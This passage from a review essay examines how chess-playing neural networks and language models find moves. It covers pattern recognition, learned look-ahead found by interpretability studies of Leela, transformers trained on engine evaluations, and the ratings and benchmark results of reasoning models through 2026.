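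Most researchers now accept that recognition and search work together. Chabris and Hearst concluded that both are important, and Gobet replied that he had never disputed this. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon point out that Chase and Simon had already described recognition as part of search. A player recognises a pattern that suggests a move, then imagines the board after that move. Patterns in the new position suggest the reply, and the process repeats.

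Gobet turned this into a computer model called SEARCH in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997). The model estimates how far ahead a player of a given skill will look, but does not play chess itself. It assumes that each mental operation takes time and that the imagined board gets less clear as the player looks deeper. With 150,000 chunks, which Gobet takes as roughly grandmaster level, templates supply 62% of the moves the model considers, smaller chunks supply 23%, and slower rules of thumb supply the rest. These shares follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of grandmasters.

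In the model, knowing more patterns has two opposite effects on search. Good moves come to mind faster, and a whole sequence may come as a unit, so the player can look further ahead. But the player can also judge a position sooner, which makes further search unnecessary. Average search depth therefore keeps rising with skill, but by smaller amounts at higher levels. This fits the clear differences Charness and Gobet found between weaker and stronger players, and explains why de Groot found so little difference between experts and grandmasters.

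## How much look-ahead a network does without writing anything down

A human player who is unsure of a move can keep calculating, but a network that has to produce its move in one forward pass can't, because each layer runs only once. An obvious recapture gets as much computation as a mate in six. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so searching every line four half-moves deep would reach about 810,000 final positions, and six half-moves deep about 729 million. The number of layers also limits how many steps can build on one another, since each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. A language model gets an extra pass for each token of its prompt, but the prompt doesn't get longer when the position is difficult.

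A network can still play as if it had searched. If it trains on the results of an engine's search, its weights can absorb much of what the engine worked out. It may also look ahead a little as it runs, with early layers finding promising moves, middle layers working out what follows, and late layers making the choice. Arguments about this often run four claims together:

- Memorized games: the network plays moves it has stored for positions it saw in training.
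- Generalizing recognition: the network judges new positions by what they have in common with familiar ones, without working out later moves.
- Learned look-ahead: during the pass, the network represents particular later moves and uses them to choose the first one.
- General search: the network compares many lines in any kind of position, and goes deeper where the position requires it.

### A transformer trained on an engine's judgements

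Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of an engine's search a network can learn to reproduce. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of winning chances, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million weights (the kind of network behind most language models) to predict these estimates.

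The network reads a FEN and one possible move. It divides the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and gives each bin a probability. Its estimate for move a in position s is the average

Q(s, a) = Σₖ zₖ · P(k | s, a)

where zₖ is the winning chance that bin k stands for. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate. This takes about 30 forward passes per move, but none of them generates a reply.

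Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the best move in a single pass. With the same number of training examples, these were about 250 Elo points weaker than the networks that score each move in a separate pass. The gap may come from the training labels rather than the extra passes, because a label that gives only the best move contains less information than an estimate of winning chances.

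The large network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. The table compares it with other players in an internal tournament and on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned by playing itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modeled on it. In these programs, the policy network proposes moves, and each simulation is one step of external search.

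| Player | External search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

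Search still adds a lot of playing strength. By the Elo formula, Leela with 400 simulations would score about 96% against its policy network alone. The transformer remained about 400 Elo points below the Stockfish setting that produced its training data.

The transformer's Lichess rating was 2299 against bots, almost 600 points lower than against humans. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. Humans resign lost positions while bots play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a win. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which engines punish more reliably than humans do. Strong players who reviewed its games supported the third explanation. They found that most of its losses to bots each came from a single tactical blunder. A short search would catch many of these blunders.

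The 2895 rating is for blitz, which suits a network that doesn't play better with more time, so it doesn't show that the network would match grandmasters in slow games. The program also had some help from Stockfish. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network tended to switch between different ways of winning. When it estimated winning chances above 99% for each of its five top-rated moves and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest.

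The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorized games can't explain these results. It must have learned something that applies to new positions, but its scores don't show whether it recognizes patterns or looks ahead.

If a network searches step by step, more layers should allow a deeper search. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small network while keeping the number of weights the same. It solved 79.5% of 1,000 puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. These differences are within the margin of error, so there is no sign of a benefit beyond 8 layers. The test is weak, though, because the deeper networks had narrower layers. A 4-layer network also did worse than a 2-layer one (40.5% against 54.7%), which suggests that training sometimes went badly.

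Total computation is not a good guide either. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched earlier grandmaster-level transformers with a thirtieth of the computation by giving the network a better way to represent how squares relate to each other.

### A fine-tuned Llama

The network that Ruoss and colleagues built outputs only an estimate of winning chances. It can't read a sentence, so it is not a general language model. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, used Ruoss's dataset to fine-tune a language model, a version of Meta's Llama with 1.3 billion weights. Each prompt contained a FEN, with a separate token for every piece and empty square, and a list of the legal moves. The model learned to complete the prompt with Stockfish's best move.

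Before fine-tuning, Llama gave the best move in about 0.6% of roughly 12,800 test positions. Afterwards it gave the best move in 58%, and 99.91% of its moves were legal. Picking at random from 30 legal moves would find the best one about 3% of the time, so Llama must often have failed to give a usable answer before fine-tuning, which makes the 0.6% a poor measure of what it knew about chess. Fine-tuning lasted 200,000 steps and took about three weeks, which is far too much training to count as drawing out a latent skill. The experiment shows what a language model's network can learn, but not what Llama could already do.

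Junkin and Nathanson estimate the fine-tuned model's rating at 2630, based on 1,000 games against each of eleven weakened levels of Stockfish. Another network's results make this figure look doubtful. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights on nearly all of the same dataset, also to name Stockfish's best move. It found that move in 56.3% of test positions, almost as often as the Llama model did, but it finished slightly below Stockfish's level 3, a level that Junkin and Nathanson rate at 1742.

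A gap of about 900 points is hard to reconcile with such similar accuracy, although the two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the test positions differed and a Stockfish level gets stronger with more time to search. The figure of 2630 also comes from a single training run. The Llama model clearly plays well, but its rating could be off by hundreds of points.

### Later moves inside Leela

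To find out whether a network looks ahead, researchers have to examine what happens during a forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) does this for Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and 109 million weights and reaches a Lichess rating above 2600 with one forward pass per move. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can study the activations for each square separately at every layer.

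The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since these might not require look-ahead. They also removed the puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, because the researchers would not have known which later moves to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

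Their main method was activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but only slightly affected the weaker network's, so that the difference would matter only to a deeper analysis. They ran Leela on both boards, copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely Leela became to choose the right move.

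The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. In the example this is h4, although the network only has to choose the first move, knight to g6. Patching this square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

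Jenner and colleagues then traced how this information reaches the first move. Leela's attention heads carry information between squares, and each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the later move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the single weight for that pair to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

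Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook or a knight. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would make the later move and blocked them from carrying information out of its destination square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles, while doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the most persuasive of the results because the piece has not yet reached that square, so the network appears to work out what the piece would do there.

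Finally, they trained a probe to find the later move's destination from the activations. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

Together, these results are good evidence of learned look-ahead, but only for a small set of positions. The selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original set, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play, so they did not test whether Leela compares different lines.

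Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer solutions and found traces of moves up to the seventh half-move, which is the player's own fourth move. The probe's accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh half-move, though still better than for a random network. The layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth and seventh half-moves. This depended more on the pattern of destination squares than on how far ahead the move was, and the head mattered most when the line ended in checkmate.

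Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. This suggests that the network compares at least two lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not shown. Such a comparison is still much less than general search, which would have to work in every kind of position.

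Cruz acknowledges that the tests can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn that a certain arrangement of pieces allows a sacrifice followed by a rook check, and activate the whole sequence at once. Human players do something similar when a familiar pattern brings a series of moves to mind. Such a network would still represent later moves and use them, so learned look-ahead is a fair description, but it might work only for sequences like those in the network's training.

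### Solutions that the last layers discard

A network may not play the move that its internal look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final move-choosing step to the activations of each earlier layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They found many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, where an intermediate layer chose the right move but the full network did not.

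They collected 8,648 such puzzles using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Nearly half ended in checkmate, many in two moves. Leela also has an output that estimates who is winning, and in 97.0% of these puzzles it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela chose.

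Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching and probing on these puzzles and found signs of look-ahead similar to those in solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The probe found the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They also found that the late layers increasingly favour safe moves, so they shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made Leela's choice of move less sensitive to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

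These solutions are a latent capability, which a change to the activations drew out. The override doesn't seem to match Leela's training targets. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates those targets on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. Sacrifices usually fail in ordinary games, so a general preference for safety may have carried over to rare positions where it is wrong.

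It is less clear that steering works mainly by uncovering solutions the network has already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The percentages Sandmann and colleagues report imply that about 280 of the 519 were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were puzzles no layer had solved. Aggressive moves succeed far more often in puzzles than in normal games, so making the network play more aggressively should raise its score even in positions where it had not looked ahead successfully.

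### Puzzle scores and pattern matching

Language models make similarly uneven mistakes. Carlini expected puzzles to be the hardest test for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because he assumed that a model predicting the next word doesn't look ahead. In one puzzle rated 2600, the model captured on e5 with its queen even though a pawn defended the square. The capture works because taking the queen would allow checkmate on the back rank. But in a trivial puzzle that only required pushing a pawn, the model pushed the wrong one. Ruoss and colleagues later gave the same model their 10,000 puzzles, using Carlini's method of supplying the whole game, and it solved 66.5%, more than AlphaZero's policy network.

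A person who could calculate the queen capture would be unlikely to miss the pawn move, so the contrast looks like evidence that Carlini's model relies on recognition alone. A pattern that people find difficult might be common in the training text, and an easy one might be rare. But Leela's forgotten puzzles weaken this argument, since Leela shows signs of look-ahead and still misses checkmates in two. Carlini's model also predicts what players would do, and players sometimes miss easy moves, so these two examples can't show whether it looks ahead.

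In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) argues more broadly that high puzzle scores come largely from pattern matching. He trained KinGPT, a language model with only 25 million weights, on about 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves. Nearly all the positions came from Lichess puzzles, and he removed any that appeared in his tests. KinGPT found every move of the solution in 74.5% of 300 checkmate puzzles, compared with 16.1% for ChessGPT, a 3-billion-weight language model fine-tuned on chess games, puzzles and websites.

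KinGPT also chose the right first move in 70.3% of a broader set of puzzles, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-weight model that writes out some reasoning before it answers. This comparison is looser because C1-4B's developers had not released the model or its test puzzles, so Tang used their published scores and drew his own sample from the same 20 categories.

ChessGPT may also be better than its score here suggests. Its developers reported that its accuracy on mate-in-one puzzles rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt stated the engine's evaluation. Tang tried this on his own puzzles, which included longer mates, and accuracy per position rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%. He suspects the model is sensitive to puzzle difficulty or prompt format. If format is the reason, KinGPT leads partly because ChessGPT was under-elicited.

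Even so, a tiny model with no other abilities can do very well on puzzles, so a high score is poor evidence that a larger model understands chess more broadly. KinGPT may still do more than match patterns. Tang excluded the test positions from training, so the model must generalize, at least to new puzzles of a familiar kind. Nobody has looked inside it for signs of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues found such signs in a network with about four times as many weights, and they could not have found them from its output alone.

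Tang also trained a version of KinGPT on positions from engine games instead of puzzles. It found the best move in only 2.2% of positions. However, it had just 54,681 training positions, about 240 times fewer than the puzzle version, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. Because it had barely learned the rules, its low score is weak evidence about whether learning to play games builds skill at puzzles.

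### Shuffled pieces and changed rules

A better way to test for memorization is to have the network play Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows at the start. This makes memorized openings useless but changes almost none of the other rules, so an engine that searches should lose little strength. Ruoss and colleagues entered a 9-million-weight version of their transformer in Chess960 against bots on Lichess, and its rating was 1539, compared with 2054 in normal chess.

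Mészáros and colleagues designed a series of such tests. They removed from their training data every position with three queens, two bishops on squares of the same colour, or any other arrangement that requires a pawn promotion. Then they tested the network on those positions, on shuffled starts, and on invented boards with up to 15 white knights. They let the network choose any move, legal or not.

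| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with excluded arrangements | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's grasp of the rules held up much better than its choice of moves, but the right-hand column exaggerates the difference. Disagreeing with Stockfish isn't always a mistake, because several moves are equally good at the start of a game, and a player with 15 knights can probably win in many ways. On puzzles, which have one clearly best move, the network did almost as well with the excluded arrangements as with ordinary ones.

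Complete games are more informative. In normal chess, the network ranked between levels 2 and 3 of Stockfish, but in Chess960 it ranked between levels 0 and 1, even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Against humans and bots on Lichess, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in normal chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so the shuffled start handicaps both sides.

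They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network still made legal moves about 96% of the time. Playing Black, it won 76 of 250 games against weakened engines, although it had never trained for that goal. But it finished last in the tournament, and its Lichess rating of 1178 was higher than those of only 8.4% of players.

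These results fit well with the idea that the network recognizes patterns and generalizes from them. A network that had only memorized positions would fail completely on new arrangements, and one with a general ability to search would not drop two Stockfish levels when the pieces start on different squares. The tests are less informative about learned look-ahead, since a network might follow a line correctly for several half-moves and then misjudge the final position because it looks unfamiliar.

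### What carries over to language models

Memorized games can't explain how language models play either, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and Karvonen's small networks both coped with new positions. These models must at least recognize patterns that generalize to positions they haven't seen. Carlini's absurd game histories are evidence against general search, as they were against a hidden chess engine, because a search would use only the current position.

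The finding of learned look-ahead in Leela is much harder to transfer to language models. Leela receives the board directly, with one token per square, and every square can exchange information with every other. It trains on the results of a search. A language model reading PGN has to reconstruct the board from the moves, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. It also learns mainly from human games. Any of these differences could prevent look-ahead from developing, or leave too few layers for it once the network has reconstructed the board. Jenner and colleagues say they can't draw immediate conclusions about language models from their results.

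The fine-tuned Llama removes some of these doubts, because it reads from left to right and learned to play well with no written reasoning, at least when the prompt gives it the board and the legal moves. Nobody knows whether it looks ahead, but researchers could find out by patching its activations, as they did with Leela's. Karvonen's networks, which read only moves, would make a useful comparison.

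There is more direct evidence that language models discard correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which a prompt contained false examples. The right answer was readable in the model's middle layers, but later layers replaced it with a wrong one. The tasks did not involve chess, and the prompt caused the errors, rather than a preference for safe moves. Still, the experiments show that a language model's output can be worse than an answer it has already computed.

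## Reasoning models and search in written steps

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single forward pass. Writing out its reasoning lets it spread a long calculation over many passes, because it runs a new pass for each token and can use the intermediate results it has already written.

### Following a line in writing

An old opening trap, Légal's mate, makes a convenient example. The game begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bc4 Bg4 4. Nc3 g6, and it is White's turn. The knight on f3 seems unable to move, because it shields White's queen from the bishop on g4. A model could work through the position like this:

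1. Restate the board. Black's king is still on e8, and White's bishop on c4 attacks the pawn on f7 beside it.
2. List candidate moves. White could play h3, attacking the bishop, or Nxe5, which takes a pawn but exposes the queen.
3. Follow the greedy reply to Nxe5. After 5... Bxd1 6. Bxf7+, White's knight on e5 protects the bishop and covers d7, so Black's only legal move is 6... Ke7. Then 7. Nd5 is checkmate.
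4. Follow a more careful reply. After 5... dxe5 6. Qxg4, each side has lost a knight or a bishop, and White is a pawn ahead.
5. Choose Nxe5, because it wins at least a pawn.

Once the text contains 6. Bxf7+ Ke7, the next pass only has to find a checkmate in one move. Without written steps, the network would have to work out all five half-moves within its layers or recognize the pattern. Légal's mate is famous, so a model may well have memorized it, but writing out the moves also works in positions that nobody has written about.

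Written search has to be very selective. Even at one token each, the roughly 810,000 positions four half-moves ahead would use most of the million tokens a model gets for each position in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025). A model therefore needs some way to pick a few promising moves, as human players do by pattern recognition. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) counted an average of 23.8 half-moves in the explanations that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave for its choices. De Groot's grandmasters considered about 35 positions. The count for Sol includes only the finished explanation, and the model may have considered many more half-moves in its reasoning beforehand.

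Errors in written reasoning can also carry into later steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time. It can go back and check, but a misplaced piece in the first step spoils every later step that depends on it. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned carefully from an incorrect board position.

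### Reasoning models in 2025

In the main tests by Kolasani and colleagues, models played 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On average, reasoning models won 45.4% of their games and non-reasoning models won 0.7%. Both averages leave out the 35 models that scored zero, some of which were reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written steps, because the two groups differ in age, size and other training.

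Some non-reasoning models followed the harness's instructions perfectly but still couldn't win. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o never forfeited in its 30 games, but it drew 27 of them, and its games averaged 195 of the 200 half-moves allowed. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 games in about 20 moves each.

Forfeits were common partly because a single move typically took three correctly formatted commands. Some models surrounded the command with commentary, and others kept requesting the same information until they ran out of steps. A model that fails on only 1.3% of its moves will forfeit about 73% of games that would otherwise last 100 moves, which is close to the average forfeit rate for the non-reasoning models. Weak play also led to more forfeits, because a model that can't force checkmate has to keep answering until the move limit. Some of the reasoning models'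 advantage in following instructions may therefore come from winning sooner.

Kolasani and colleagues estimated ratings for the strongest models from games against the Dragon engine. The highest was 758 on the chess.com scale, for o3 at low effort, somewhat above the average user's 611. Applying their method to their game counts gives a 95% margin of about 65 points either way, but this assumes that results follow the Elo formula, and o3's results follow it poorly. The last column gives the expected scores with Black for a player with o3's rating.

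| Dragon level | Dragon's rating | Games | o3's score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 33 | 81.8% | 94% |
| 2 | 375 | 33 | 72.7% | 88% |
| 3 | 500 | 33 | 75.8% | 78% |
| 4 | 625 | 33 | 68.2% | 64% |
| 5 | 750 | 32 | 71.9% | 46% |
| 10 | 1375 | 33 | 3.0% | 2% |

The model did almost as well against level 5 as against level 1, even though the two levels are rated 500 points apart. Its estimated rating would be about 545 from the level 1 games alone and about 950 from the level 5 games alone.

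Timeouts are one possible reason. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes failed to reply within ten minutes, which Kolasani and colleagues counted as a loss in the games against Dragon. A model would lose games this way even against a very weak opponent. The levels may also be closer in strength than their ratings suggest. Grok 3 Mini, which did not have the timeout problem, scored 51.5% against level 1 and 25.0% against level 5, where the formula predicts about 6%. If either explanation is right, 758 is a poor guide to how o3 would do against people with that rating.

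### Longer reasoning and repeated runs

Some reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. Comparing effort settings is cleaner than comparing reasoning models with other models, because the weights stay the same. The results for o4-mini are below, with the number of games in brackets.

| Effort | Tokens per move | Score against random mover | Score against Dragon level 1 |
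|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 680 | 70.9% (74) | 30.3% (33) |
| Medium | 2,156 | 84.3% (159) | 53.8% (40) |
| High | 5,695 | 96.1% (38) | 61.1% (27) |

The improvement from low to high effort is too large to be due to chance against either opponent. From medium to high, the gain against Dragon is well within the margin of error. That gain may also understate the benefit of higher effort, since timeouts were more common at higher effort and counted as losses only against Dragon. The older o3-mini gained more against Dragon, from 10.6% at low effort to 39.5% at medium and 67.7% at high.

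o4-mini also chose better individual moves at medium effort than at low effort. Blunders fell from 11.2% to 4.2% of its moves, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%.

Running the model several times helped much less. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort propose a reply, and one copy at medium effort combine the proposals. Three copies did slightly better than a single run at medium effort, and five did slightly worse. Separate runs may repeat the same short analysis, while a longer run can follow a line further or recheck it. Groups of models had helped DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro far more, but those models had many forfeits to eliminate, and o4-mini had none against the random mover.

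### Ratings in 2026

Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, began running chess games between language models in August 2025. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, o3 came first with an estimated human rating of 1686, and Grok was second with 1395. The models received only text, with no tools and nothing to check their moves. Each pair played at least 40 games, though Google had promised over a hundred in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. If o3 played 40 games against each of the seven other models, chance would shift its rating by only about 40 points either way, too little to explain its 291-point lead. Converting the results to a human rating adds uncertainty that more games between models can't reduce.

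*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places by 2 February 2026, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow the search, much as people do. As evidence, Kelly cites the models' written thoughts, which mention piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. These terms are common in chess books, so a model could mention them without using them to choose its move.

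Another project, the AI Chess Leaderboard, keeps separate lists for models that continue a game and models that reason. According to the *AI Benchmark Digest* of 26 April 2026 (Doroshenko, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro led the 214 models on the continuation list with 1810 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led the 265 models on the reasoning list with 1869. If the lists share a scale, the best reasoning result is only 59 points higher.

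This gap is much smaller than the one Kolasani and colleagues found between reasoning models and others, but it doesn't show that reasoning has stopped helping. Different models lead the two lists, and Doroshenko gives no game counts or margins of error. Gemini 3 Pro is also a reasoning model, and may do some hidden reasoning before it continues a game. Comparing the same model on both lists, with its hidden reasoning limited on one, would be a fairer test. The continuation format could still have its own advantage, since it presumably looks more like a game archive.

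Reasoning models can also fail a chess puzzle by running out of tokens before they answer. Epoch AI's benchmark has 100 new positions, each with one best move, and no frontier model had reached 40% when it came out in December 2025. Five human players rated from 1700 to 2400 each tried about 20 of the positions, and the best two got 75%. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often used up their tokens without submitting an answer. Epoch AI then re-ran the models with a new harness that prompts a model to continue if its reply is cut short and requires an immediate answer when it reaches the total token limit. Scores were broadly similar overall.

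### Three ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro led the AI Chess Leaderboard's reasoning list with a rating of 1869. It also came first on ChessBench, a separate benchmark, but with a rating of only 1149. The ChessBench rating comes from a summary dated 28 July (*ChessBench*, 2026). The academic blogger who posted the summary says that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote it (jonathan, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, 2026). Bhaskar and colleagues measured a third rating for their own comparison.

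| Test | Date | Rating | Games | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench | July 2026 | 1149 | Not given | Not given |
| AI Chess Leaderboard, reasoning | April 2026 | 1869 | Not given | Not given |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | October 2026 | 2201 | 32 | About ±175 |

The margin in the last row is calculated from the opponents' ratings. None of these tests includes Google's newer Gemini 4, so they don't set an upper limit for language models at the end of 2026.

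Chance can't explain a gap of more than 1,000 points, but the choice of scale might explain most of it. The average chess.com rating is about 900 points below the median Lichess rating, and Bhaskar and colleagues tied their ratings to the Lichess scale. The model's ratings on two lists could therefore differ by 720 points even if it played equally well in both cases. The same model ranks first on both lists, which fits this explanation.

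Even on a single scale, changing only the opponent's level can shift a model's rating by 400 points, as o3's games against Dragon show. A model that beats weak engines only 80% of the time, because it occasionally times out or blunders, will get a low rating from those games and a higher one from games against stronger engines.

Forfeits probably account for a smaller part. ChessBench's coherence score is the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games that contain no illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coherence was 0.810, so at most 19% of its games can have included an illegal move. (The summary's 8.5% limit for the best model is actually GPT-5.4's.) Forfeiting 19% of its games would reduce a 50% score to 40.5%, a drop of about 67 rating points. From a 75% score, the drop would be about 115 points.

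Prompts and effort settings can have larger effects. On ChessBench, giving a Claude Opus model a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The switch to FEN that helped o4-mini against a random mover is equivalent to a gain of about 335 points by the Elo formula. Raising effort from low to high added about 220 points for o4-mini against Dragon, and about 500 for o3-mini. All these figures overlap, so it would be wrong to add them together. For instance, a better prompt also prevents forfeits.

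Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in both harnesses against the same engine, at the same effort setting, would show how much of the gap is due to the scale. Until then, neither 1149 nor 1869 supports a claim that the model plays like a beginner or a strong club player.

### A language model with a chess network inside

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton built Queen, a model that writes an explanation and recommends a move. They rate it at 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters playing blitz there. The rating comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engines, and has a margin of error of about 160 points either way. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was 2071.

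Queen combines two existing networks. A version of Leela's chess network with 240 million weights reads the position. SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights and little or no chess training, writes the text. Additional layers between them let SmolLM3 use Leela's activations for every token it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only these layers and some new tokens for squares and pieces, using questions about the board, including what it would look like after up to eight more moves. They then fine-tuned the system on 8,402 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

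The rest of the training resembles a rule from the mathematics of planning called the Bellman update. In chess, the value V of a position s for the player to move is

V(s) = maxₐ [−V(sₐ)]

where sₐ is the position after move a. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Working out the values one move later and applying this rule gives a better value for the current position. A program can then train a network to produce that better value directly.

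Queen's training does this with text. The model suggests three moves and writes an analysis of the position after each. Another language model, Qwen3.8 27B, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. Stockfish removes explanations whose main line is worse than the one Queen first gave, and Queen trains on the rest. Seven rounds raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697, with one dip along the way.

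To find out how much the system depended on Leela, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version without it and gave that version a list of the pieces and their squares instead. They tested it before the seven rounds, when the full system was rated 1782. The version without Leela lost all 32 games, and they list its rating as 514. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) subtracts this from 2697 and concludes that removing the engine lowers the rating by 2,183 points, but the two figures come from different stages of training.

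A player who loses every game could have any sufficiently low rating, so the figure of 514 isn't a measurement either. Another model that lost all 32 games got the same number. The weakest opponent was rated 1978. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1400 would expect about a third of a point from the whole series and would probably lose every game too. The puzzle results are more informative. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the first move avoided a serious mistake 73.9% of the time with Leela and 9.7% without it.

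Queen's rating is therefore weak evidence of any chess ability latent in SmolLM3. The language model had a complete list of the pieces and the same initial training, and it still played badly. Much of the strength comes from Leela's network, which is rated 2987 on its own, according to Novaknown's report on the Princeton paper. But connecting Leela was not enough, because the language model also had to learn to read Leela's activations. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept Leela but skipped the training on board questions, the system again lost all 32 games and avoided mistakes in only 1.3% of puzzles.

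Queen has a chess network inside it, and Sol and Gemini played without one. Queen's lead over them is therefore better evidence about what a combined system can do, and doesn't show that a small general model can outplay a large one.

### Whether the writing determines the move

A model that writes an analysis and then plays a good move may have found the move through the analysis, or it may have settled on the move in an early forward pass and then written a justification. The same model plays better at effort settings where it writes more, which is some evidence that the writing matters. But the extra forward passes could help even if the text were mostly padding, as with Dynomight's repetition trick.

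To check whether Queen just copies Leela's move and adds an explanation, Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as the best one. Queen played Leela's first choice in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. The researchers conclude that Queen doesn't simply reproduce Leela's choices.

This is weak evidence that the analysis determines the move. Picking at random among five equally good moves would match Leela only about 20% of the time, so Leela's choice strongly influences Queen's. When Queen chooses a different move, it may have read Leela's activations imperfectly. A more direct test would compare the move Queen gives before writing anything with the one it gives after a full analysis.

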